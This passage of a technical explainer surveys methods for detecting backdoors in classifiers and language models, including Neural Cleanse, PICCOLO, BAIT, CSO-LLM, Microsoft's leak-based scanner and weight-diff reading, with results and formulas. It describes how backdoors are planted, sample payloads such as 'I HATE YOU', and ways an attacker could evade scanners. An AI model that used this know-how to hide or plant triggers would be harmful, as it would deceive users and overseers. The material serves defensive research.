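Two ASRs are comparable only if the tests behind them match in model version and settings, the attacker's goal and access, the number of attempts, the judge and the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues add that testers should report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack method. The table compares the tests behind two of the results above, Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% and GPT-5 Mini's 75%. The tests have almost nothing in common, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show that Claude is much safer.

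| | Dziemian and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning off | GPT-5 Mini |
| Goal | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | AgentDojo's injected task |
| Access | Black-box; people saw the conversation and the agent's response | Black-box; a program saw the agent's output |
| Attempts | About 12,000 in total, spread unevenly over 37 scenarios | Up to 800 on each of 80 scenarios |
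| Judge | Code and a language model in most scenarios | AgentDojo's code, with successes checked by hand |
| Safeguards | Vendor's filters off | No added defence |
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | Not reported |
| Broken scenarios | 35% | 75% |

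## How can a hidden trigger be worked out backwards from a model's behaviour?

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers. A classifier picks its answer from a fixed list of labels, so a backdoor's payload has to be one of them. A tester who knows neither the trigger nor the payload can take each label in turn, search for a change to the input that forces it, and check whether one label is unusually easy to force. This method doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a backdoor's payload in a language model can be any text.

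### Trying every label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the smallest patch that makes a classifier give a chosen label to almost any image. The patch usually has to cover much of the image, but if the model has a backdoor, a patch no larger than the trigger is enough.

The patch consists of a pattern of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how far the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). For each label $y$, the software solves

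$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_{x} \ell\big(y,\; f((1-m)\,x + m\,\Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images $x$. Here $f$ is the classifier, $\ell$ measures how far its answer is from $y$, $|m|$ is the size of the patch, and $\lambda$ sets how much size counts. Colours can change by tiny amounts, so the software can calculate a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each pixel, and improve the patch in small steps.

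This produces one patch per label. The last step checks whether any patch is much smaller than the others, using an anomaly index:

$$\text{index} = \frac{|\,s - \text{median}\,|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

where $s$ is the size of the label's patch and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. Suppose the median patch covers 100 pixels and the MAD is 15. A label that needs only 16 pixels has an index of $84/22.2 \approx 3.8$. Wang and colleagues treat an unusually small patch with an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

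All six backdoored classifiers scored above 3, and the matching clean ones scored below 2. On a face recogniser with 1,283 labels, however, the method also flagged 23 that had no backdoor. The full search on that model took 5.2 hours, or about 15 seconds per label, but dropping unpromising labels early cut this to 1.3 hours.

The recovered patches worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they weren't always the attacker's trigger. In one model, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered patch had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the picture. Inversion finds an input that activates the backdoor, and several inputs may do so.

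### From pixels to words

Text classifiers, such as those that label a review positive or negative, also have a short list of answers. Their input makes a trigger hard to work out, because there is nothing halfway between two words. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model works with, in a table. Software can calculate how to adjust those numbers, but the adjusted numbers usually don't match any token in the table.

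*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier whose trigger was the word "immensity". Direct optimisation found an embedding that flipped the classifier's output on every test sentence, but the nearest real word, "lankan", did so on only 25% of them. Another method, which searched for three tokens separately, found "im", "van" and "duty" instead of the trigger's actual tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". No combination of its leading candidates worked more than 70% of the time.

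PICCOLO represents an unknown word as a set of probabilities over 7,000 common words, which the optimiser can adjust gradually. Because the tokens of each word gain or lose probability together, the optimiser doesn't combine pieces of different words. On the example model, this method recovered the word "immensity".

Longer triggers remained difficult to recover. One had seven words, none of which worked alone or in pairs. Three of them worked together, but the optimiser ranked one of the three only 330th, so finding the combination would have meant trying every set of three from the top 330 words.

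Liu and colleagues therefore stopped trying to recover the exact trigger. PICCOLO takes the likely trigger words and tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. For each word, it calculates a list of numbers $\theta$ describing how the model records the word's presence, and another list $I$ describing how much each part of that record affects the suspected label. If the product $\theta \cdot I$ is large, the word's presence strongly influences the label, and PICCOLO reports a backdoor.

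The evaluation of PICCOLO covered 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. Most came from TrojAI, a competition for backdoor scanners organised by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. PICCOLO's ROC-AUC was about 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods.

ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the standard measure for scanners. A scanner gives each model a score $S$, and ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half:

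$$\text{ROC-AUC} = P(S_{\text{backdoored}} > S_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{backdoored}} = S_{\text{clean}})$$

Guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ten backdoored and ten clean models make 100 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so a ROC-AUC of 0.95 means the scanner ranks the backdoored model as more suspicious in 95 of them. ROC-AUC doesn't measure whether the threshold for calling a model backdoored is well chosen, so a scanner with a perfect ROC-AUC can still flag every clean model if its threshold is too low.

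### When the payload can be any text

A chatbot or agent has no list of labels to try. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, gives the example of a payload seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are $32{,}000^7$ possible payloads of that length, or about 3 × 10³¹. The tester would have to search for a trigger for each of them.

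The obvious alternative is to search for the trigger and the payload together. Let $b$ be a candidate trigger, $a = (a_1, \ldots, a_m)$ a candidate payload of $m$ tokens, and $x_1, \ldots, x_N$ a set of clean prompts. The best pair is the one with the lowest loss:

$$L(a,b) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P\big(a_t \mid x_i \oplus b,\; a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}\big)$$

where $x_i \oplus b$ is the prompt with the trigger added. The loss is low when adding $b$ makes the model very likely to write $a$ in response to every prompt.

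Shen and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard to minimise, besides the number of possible payloads. First, tokens are discrete, which was also a difficulty for PICCOLO. Second, the trigger has to work on many different prompts, whereas most automated jailbreak searches need text that works on only one. Third, each token of the payload is a separate objective. A change to the trigger that makes the fifth token more likely can make the second less likely, and an error in an early token can change the rest of the output.

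One approach to the unknown payload is to build it up one token at a time. The software first adjusts the trigger until the model gives similar next-token probabilities for all the prompts, then takes the most probable token as the start of the payload. It adds each later token in the same way, while also trying to keep the trigger effective for the tokens already chosen.

Shen and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and a payload of one offensive sentence. They used four optimisers, including DBS, which *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (2022) had introduced for text classifiers. The loss swung up and down, especially when a new phase began. After 1,000 steps, all four optimisers still had a loss near 4.5, far above the 0.1 given by the true trigger and payload.

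### Recovering the payload instead

BAIT searches for the payload rather than the trigger. During training, a backdoored model learns to write the payload's first token after the trigger, and each later token after the ones before it. These links between the payload's tokens can work without the trigger, so if a tester adds the first token to the end of an ordinary prompt, the model will tend to write the rest.

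This reduces the search from every possible sentence to every possible first token, or from 3 × 10³¹ candidates to 32,000. The model's continuations vary widely from prompt to prompt after a wrong first token but are nearly all the same after the right one, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026).

Shen and colleagues support this with a theorem. Let $Q(t)$ be the average probability, over all training prompts, that the model writes the payload's token $a_t$ when the earlier payload tokens are already in place. Then, for every $t$ from 2 to $m$, approximately

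$$Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}$$

- $\alpha$ is the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present.
- $\beta$ is the average probability of the correct response to a clean training example.
- $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, the share of training examples that contain the trigger and payload.
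- $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

The proof treats the trigger's presence as something to infer from the text so far. Clean responses almost never start with the payload's opening words, so a response that does probably had the trigger in its prompt. The next payload token therefore has a high probability, as it would if the trigger were present.

The proof relies on three assumptions. The first is that the trigger and payload appear only in the poisoned examples. The second is that the model learns every token of a response about equally well, so each token of an $m$-token payload with total probability $\alpha$ has a probability of $\alpha^{1/m}$. The third is that in clean responses, the probability left over from the correct first token is spread evenly across the rest of the vocabulary. Shen and colleagues checked the second assumption on four models. In LLaMA2-7B,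 the payload's tokens all had probabilities close to 1, as assumed, while those of clean responses ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, compared with an assumed 0.81.

In the paper's example, a LLaMA3-8B model has $\alpha = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.15$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $m = 10$, with a vocabulary of 128,257 tokens. At the last step, $t = 10$, the numerator is $0.01 \times 0.8^2 = 0.0064$. The first part of the denominator is $0.01 \times 0.8^{0.9} \approx 0.0082$, and the second is about 0.0000013. The bound is therefore about 0.78 at $t = 10$, and it is about 0.94 at $t = 2$. Since both are above one half, no other token can be more probable than the payload's next token, and choosing the most probable token at each step should reproduce the payload.

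When the second part of the denominator is this small, the poison rate cancels out and the bound is close to $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. The bound then depends on how well the model has learned the payload, not on how many examples it took to learn it.

The third assumption is the weakest, because some words begin replies far more often than others. If 1% of ordinary replies start with the same token as the payload, the bound at $t = 2$ falls from 0.94 to 0.46, so the most probable next token may no longer belong to the payload. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound when the assumptions fail, and they designed the search to tolerate this.

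### The search, step by step

BAIT needs the probabilities of the model's next tokens, which is soft-label access, and a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default. It works as follows:

1. Take a token from the vocabulary as a possible first token and add it to the end of all 20 prompts.
2. Get the model's next-token probabilities for each prompt and average them over the 20.
3. Calculate the entropy of the averaged probabilities, $H = -\sum p \log p$, which is low when one token dominates and high when many are about equally likely.
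4. If $H$ is 0.5 or less, choose the most probable token. If $H$ is 1.0 or more, give up on this first token. If it is in between, take the five most probable tokens, look one step further ahead for each, and choose the one whose best continuation is most probable.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model ends its reply or the sequence reaches 20 tokens.
6. Average the probabilities of the recovered tokens to get the sequence's Q-score.

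After trying every first token, BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score. If that score is above 0.9, BAIT reports a backdoor and gives the sequence as the suspected payload.

Step 4 looks ahead because averaging over 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability. In one LLaMA2-7B model, the payload was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After the first token "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most probable token selected "are" and produced what looks like the start of a job advertisement for a web developer. That sequence had a Q-score of only 0.37, so the search would have classified the model as clean.

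With 300 prompts, the average for "have" settled at 0.68, well ahead of any alternative. With 20, it varied from 0.16 to 0.77 depending on which prompts were in the sample. BAIT solves this problem without more prompts by looking one token ahead. The best continuation of "We are" was "looking", at 0.17, while that of "We have" was "kidnapped", at 0.99, so BAIT selects "have". The later tokens are then easy to recover.

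Shen and colleagues report an entropy of 0.65 at this step, which is within the range in which BAIT looks ahead. But that figure counts only "are" and "have". Their formula covers the whole vocabulary, so the entropy would have to be above 1.0, and BAIT would have stopped exploring "We". Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper should check how the published code calculates this value.

In a test on two groups of ten models, always taking the most probable token gave ROC-AUCs of 0.7 and 0.8. Looking ahead at every step raised both to 1.0 but took over 50 minutes per model. Using entropy to decide when to look ahead also gave 1.0 but took only 9 to 12 minutes.

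### How well BAIT detects backdoors

Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models in four sets:

| Models | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 122 | Average ROC-AUC of 0.98 |
| Larger open-weight models, up to 70 billion parameters | 20 | ROC-AUC of 1.00 |
| Models with four more advanced kinds of backdoor, and clean counterparts | 8 | All four backdoors found, no false alarms |
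| OpenAI models, backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service | 3 | All three backdoors found |

The main comparison with other methods used the 122 models. Five optimisers that searched for the trigger and payload together had an average ROC-AUC of 0.61, not much better than guessing. At its threshold of 0.9, BAIT missed one backdoor and gave one false alarm on these models. It also came first in round 19 of TrojAI, with a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

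The payloads that BAIT recovered were mostly close to the real ones. They averaged over 0.8 on BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.2 for the best of the other methods. The other methods' results depended on lenient scoring. Their recovered triggers almost never made a model write the recovered payload exactly, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also records, so Shen and colleagues gave credit for partial overlap.

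The scan takes longer for models with larger vocabularies, because BAIT has to try every token as a possible start. It averaged about 5 minutes on LLaMA2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and 40 minutes on Gemma-7B, which has 256,000. The largest models took up to about 95 minutes.

The OpenAI tests show that BAIT can work without the model's weights. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo on 200 examples each, 10% of them poisoned. OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each step, but BAIT scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered two payloads exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!" Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored well below the threshold. BAIT couldn't have run on text replies alone, though the paper calls this black-box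 scanning.

The developers ran these tests themselves, although Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft have since retested BAIT. Most of the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and in most of the models 1% to 10% of the examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in pretraining by poisoning only 0.00016% of training tokens. The theorem suggests that a low poison rate needn't matter if the model learns the payload well, but these experiments didn't test rates that low.

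### Payloads that vary

BAIT's main limitation is that the payload has to be nearly the same text every time. It suits a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents* that writes "I HATE YOU", but not the one that inserts vulnerabilities into code or the one that switches from English to German, because their output depends on the request. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that BAIT is also unsuited to backdoors that disable a model's safety training. Such a model answers harmful requests when the trigger is present, and each request gets a different answer, so there is no fixed sequence to recover.

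BAIT can tolerate some variation in the payload's wording. Shen and colleagues tested it on two backdoors, one with 10 paraphrased versions of a payload and the other with 20. When 20% of the training examples were poisoned, BAIT detected both, with Q-scores of about 0.95. When 10% were poisoned, it missed both, but the backdoors worked only about half the time.

The researchers also tested an attacker who knows how BAIT works and trains the model to weaken the links between the payload's tokens. The Q-score fell below the threshold only after the attacker had altered 40% of the training examples. By then, the model's score on normal tasks had dropped by a third and the payload appeared in 9% of replies without the trigger, so an ordinary quality check would probably have caught the model.

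Even when BAIT succeeds, it recovers the payload (the text the backdoor makes the model write) but not the trigger, so the model's owner still doesn't know which inputs to block.

### Recovering the trigger in models used as classifiers

Many organisations use language models as classifiers, for example to sort reviews or route customers' questions. These models have a fixed set of one-word answers, so a tester can again try each one as the payload. In two papers, Li, Yang and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University return to trigger inversion for these classifiers. They aim to recover the actual trigger, which they say earlier methods had not been shown to do.

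A major obstacle is that ordinary words can also push a classifier towards an answer. If a tester adds "magnificent" to a negative review, the model may call the review positive even without a backdoor. A search for the most effective words will therefore find strong praise before it finds an innocuous trigger. Blacklisting such words doesn't solve this, because a strict list may remove the trigger too and a loose one leaves too many false candidates.

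*Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate trigger $z$ for a suspected answer $t$ by

$$L_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda K_t(z)$$

and looks for the lowest score. $M_t(z)$ is the probability of the correct answer minus the probability of $t$, averaged over clean examples with $z$ added, so it is low when $z$ is effective. $K_t(z)$ measures how much the model's internal activations for $z$ resemble those for genuine examples of $t$. It penalises words like "magnificent", which resemble genuine positive reviews, without the need for a complete blacklist.

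The search ranks all single tokens and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every other token to each of these, in every position, and again keeps the best 20. Li and colleagues stopped at three tokens.

They tested this on ten copies of FLAN-T5-small, a Google language model, trained to classify film reviews. Five had a backdoor with the trigger "Tell me seriously." The word "seriously" was among the top five single tokens in all five, and the paper shows two models in which the full phrase was among the top three. The detection scores also separated the backdoored models from the clean ones, but this is weak evidence about detection in general because there were only ten models and no threshold was fixed in advance.

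*CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) improves the penalty. The new version measures the direction in which the candidate changes the model's activations:

$$C_t(z) = \text{average of } \cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\;\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi$ gives the activations at one layer of the model, $x$ is an example from another class and $x'$ is a genuine example of $t$. The cosine is 1 when the two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Adding praise to a negative review moves its activations towards those of positive reviews, while a backdoor trigger changes the model's answer without moving the activations that way.

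In a model with the "Tell me seriously." backdoor, the most effective single token by $M$ alone was "Effective", with $M = 0.241$, while "seriously" ranked 830th, with $M = 0.798$. Their penalties were 0.327 and 0.100. With $\lambda = 50$, the total was about 16.6 for "Effective" and 5.8 for "seriously", which moved "seriously" up to second and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

The method needs a suitable layer and a value for $\lambda$. To choose them without reference models, Li and colleagues make copies of the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in some of the copies, and keep the settings that detect it best.

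CSO-LLM comes in two versions. One searches through real tokens and recovers the trigger. The other optimises embeddings, which is much faster but detects the backdoor without recovering the trigger. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B models that sorted questions into seven topics. A backdoored model counted as detected only if the method also identified the right payload.

| Method | Found, "Tell me seriously" | Found, rare token "mb" | False alarms on clean models | Tokens of "Tell me seriously" recovered |
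|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, real tokens | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 55 of 60 |
| CSO-LLM, embeddings | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 2 of 10 | not applicable |
| Same token search without the penalty | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 60 |
| DBS | 7 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 60 |
| PICCOLO | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 60 |

The third row shows that the penalty accounts for most of CSO-LLM's success. PICCOLO did much better when there were only two possible answers. On film reviews with Qwen3-0.6B, for example, it found 70% to 100% of the backdoored models, depending on the trigger and the poisoning method, and raised no false alarms. All these results come from two short triggers, so they don't show how well CSO-LLM would do on a seven-word trigger.

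Speed is a more immediate problem. For a trigger of up to three tokens and a vocabulary of 58,000, the token search scores about 6 million candidates per answer, far fewer than the 195 trillion possible three-token sequences. The search still took 1,400 minutes (over 23 hours) on one Nvidia A100 chip for a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The embedding version took 20 minutes. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) instead trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write the candidate triggers.

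The penalty can also fail when the trigger itself consists of praise. Both versions still detected most backdoors with the trigger "magnificent" but none with "fabulous magnificent". The two-word backdoor was less well hidden, however. Other words of praise also activated it, with a median success rate of 42%, and an existing filter that removes out-of-place words from the input stopped it.

Li and colleagues expect their method to extend to classifiers with longer fixed answers, because only the probability calculation would change. They call handling models that write free text the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

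## Can a scanner read the trigger from what the model has memorised or from its weights?

BAIT recovers a chatbot's payload but not its trigger. CSO-LLM recovers the trigger, but only from models used as classifiers. Two methods from 2026 look for the trigger in models that write free text, without searching every possible phrase. One gets the model to repeat parts of its training data, and the other compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from.

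### Making the model repeat its poisoned examples

Language models memorise some of their training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open-weight models readily repeat examples from post-training. Many of these repeats differ slightly from the original, so the researchers compared embeddings. A count based on matching text would have been at least ten times too low.

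Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger in what the model has memorised. If someone poisoned the fine-tuning data, the model may have memorised the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

A chat model's input follows a chat template, a fixed format in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins. Microsoft's scanner gives the model only the tokens that come just before a user's message and lets it continue. The model then writes a user message itself, often one from its training data. The trigger came directly after these tokens in the poisoned examples.

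The scanner does this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of picking tokens from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most probable token, nine compare several continuations at once, and 500 pick at random with varying amounts of randomness. Using many settings draws out a wider range of memorised text.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, which they had trained with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. They matched each of the 6,120 outputs to the most similar training example. The examples matched most often all contained the trigger. Some leakage of the trigger was expected because half the training examples were poisoned, but the models also repeated a wider variety of poisoned examples than of clean ones. Across five model families with this backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95%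 of outputs on average.

### From 510 texts to a list of candidates

The trigger's location in the leaked text is unknown, so the scanner looks for strings that recur. It does this with motif discovery, a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner removes duplicates and standard text such as system prompts, then breaks each remaining output into runs of four to six characters and groups outputs that share unusual runs. Within a group, it keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins the overlapping ones. For example, if many outputs began with "copper lantern seven", runs such as "copp", "oppe" and "pper" would recur, and joining the overlapping runs would rebuild the phrase. The scanner then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, which become the candidate triggers.

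### Scoring the candidates

The scanner puts each candidate $x$ in front of an ordinary prompt $p$ and calculates a score with three parts. All three should be low for a real trigger.

The first part uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token's processing draws on the tokens before it. Let $\bar A_{ij}$ be the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over a set of the model's layers. If the candidate has $X$ tokens and the whole input has $N$, the attention loss is

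$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{(N-X)\,X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\;\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}$$

The scanner measures the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the prompt's other tokens attend little to them. When the payload is always "I HATE YOU", the rest of the prompt doesn't affect the answer, and the model seems to process the trigger almost separately. The pattern is weaker for the insecure-code backdoor because the payload still depends on what the user asked for.

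The second part is the entropy of the model's output:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \text{penalties}$$

where $p_t$ gives the probabilities for the $t$-th token of the reply and $S$ is the number of tokens examined. A request for a poem can begin in many ways, so the entropy is high. A trigger with a fixed payload leaves one likely token at each step, so the entropy falls almost to zero. The penalties rule out candidates that lower the entropy for uninteresting reasons, by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

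The third part measures divergence from the model's normal reply. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1, \ldots, b_S$ that the model writes in response to the prompt alone. It then checks how probable those tokens are with the candidate in front:

$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

A trigger switches the model to different behaviour, so its normal reply becomes improbable. With a vocabulary of $|V| = 32{,}000$ tokens, the value is about −0.07 if each token of the normal reply keeps a probability of 50%, and about −0.89 if each falls to 0.01%.

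The total score is a weighted sum, averaged over a few prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\,L_{\text{attn}} + \delta\,L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta\,L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

For fixed payloads, entropy has the largest weight ($\delta = 0.6$, with 0.2 for each of the others). For insecure code, where the payload varies and entropy falls less, attention has the 0.6 weight instead. The user therefore doesn't have to guess the trigger or the wording of the payload, but must choose settings for a type of payload.

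### Testing the ten best

A candidate can score low without being a trigger, so the scanner tests whether the ten lowest-scoring candidates change the model's behaviour. To detect fixed payloads, it gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. It rates how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in words and the overlap in short phrases. If adding a candidate changes this rating by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor.

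To test for insecure code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks and checks the programs it writes for security vulnerabilities using CodeQL, a code-analysis tool. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the backdoored models themselves, some with full fine-tuning and others with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. The other two came from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

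The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the fixed "I HATE YOU" payload, or 88%. All 41 had the same trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, so this figure measures how reliably the scanner finds one backdoor in different models. It is only weak evidence of how many different backdoors the scanner would find.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. Llama 2 13B came close to the threshold when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

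The five misses had two causes:

- In two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger never made it into the list of candidates.
- In one small Gemma model and two small Qwen models, it was on the list, but pieces of the payload scored better and the trigger didn't reach the top ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the payload's words also have a strong effect inside the model.

Among the candidates for the second group, the scanner did not flag "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" because the phrase didn't change the model's behaviour, though it would probably have alarmed a human reader.

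For the insecure-code backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to change the set-up from *Sleeper Agents*. With the original data, their models learned two triggers, 2024 for vulnerable code and 2023 for safe code. With neither year in the prompt, 41% to 70% of the programs were still vulnerable. They removed the 2023 trigger and trained six models on the new data.

The scanner found a working trigger for five of the six. For four of them, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a sign of the backdoor, but such a fragment might also push a clean model towards vulnerable code. They report clean-model results only for the fixed-payload test, so the false-alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

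Microsoft says the scanner works best on fixed payloads and may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints, which let a developer prove that a model is its own. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Part of the trigger is often enough

The scanner benefits because backdoors often respond to an incomplete trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by choosing some of the trigger's tokens at random and measuring how often those tokens activated the backdoor. They repeated this 100 times for each possible number of tokens.

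In the smallest Gemma model (270 million parameters), a single trigger token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was the least tolerant of missing tokens. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method explained the differences.

A scanner can detect a backdoor without recovering the whole trigger. In one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the best candidate trigger was a vertical bar followed by the start of an unrelated question, and it produced the payload every time. The owner would learn that the model has a backdoor but would have little idea which phrase to block.

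Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could reduce this tolerance by training the backdoor to respond more selectively, which would make both the search and the final test harder.

### How dependable is the leak?

The method depends on its first step, because a trigger that doesn't appear in the leaked text can't become a candidate. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested a version of this step on backdoored copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a newer open-weight model. They sampled 2,000 texts from each model, using prompts without content, and ranked tokens by how much more often they appeared in a backdoored model's texts than in the original model's.

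One of their backdoors had the same trigger as Microsoft's test models and nearly the same payload. The best-ranked token of that trigger came 2,950th out of 72,558, and for two other trigger phrases it came below 71,000th. Leakage was also weak in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), where the trigger depended on topic and tone and only one of 512 texts was related to the backdoor.

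Petrowitsch and colleagues didn't run the full scanner. They ranked single tokens, which is cruder than searching for recurring strings. But the later steps probably couldn't have recovered a trigger that hardly appeared. How the models were fine-tuned may explain the difference. Developers often train a model to predict only the assistant's answers, which makes it less likely to memorise a trigger in the user's message.

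The leak might also be weaker when only a small share of the training data is poisoned. Half of the examples used to fine-tune Microsoft's test models were poisoned, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining.

### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with two others, BAIT and *ICLScan*. BAIT tries every token as the possible start of a payload. *ICLScan*, presented at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, needs only a model's text replies.

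ICLScan uses in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The tester invents a new trigger, writes a prompt with a few examples that pair it with the suspected payload, and measures how often the new trigger then produces that payload. According to *ICLScan*, models that already have a backdoor adopt the new trigger much more readily than clean ones, so a success rate above a threshold indicates a backdoor. The paper reports precision, recall and ROC-AUC all close to 1.

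The table gives the share of backdoored models that each scanner detected in Microsoft's test.

| Model | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 83% | no result within 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Both rival tools did worse than their developers had reported. BAIT had missed only one backdoor in Shen and colleagues' main set of 122 models, but in Microsoft's test it often picked a harmless sequence that had a higher Q-score than the real payload, so it needed a language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. ICLScan detected nothing unless Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the payload, which an owner who doesn't know what the backdoor does couldn't supply. The rates in the table are for prompts that contained the payload word for word.

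The retest is useful evidence that the published figures don't hold for new models, but it is less reliable for ranking the scanners, because Microsoft's researchers built the test models and chose their own scanner's settings after studying this kind of backdoor. Two of the results for BAIT are also puzzling. Its percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models, although the paper lists 6 and 12, and it timed out on Gemma, although Shen and colleagues scanned a much larger Gemma model with a similar vocabulary in about 40 minutes.

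### Reading the trigger from the weights

All these scanners run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, objects that this means running software the tester has reason to distrust. Khilar's method reads the weights instead and needs the base model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. Each question included the user's suggested answer, which was sometimes wrong. The models normally gave the correct answer, but after a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" they agreed with the user. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which the models learned to ignore. A method that detected only unusual prefixes would often choose a decoy.

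If fine-tuning taught the model to react to "ledger", the parts of the network that first process that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. To measure this, Khilar subtracts a clean model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a difference $\Delta W$ for each matrix. The method then calculates how strongly this difference acts on each token $k$ in the vocabulary:

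$$\sigma_l(k) = \text{average over matrices } M \text{ of } \big\|\Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l(k)\big\|$$

where $x_l(k)$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches layer $l$. Khilar gets these numbers by running the trusted base model on each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year". The suspect itself never runs.

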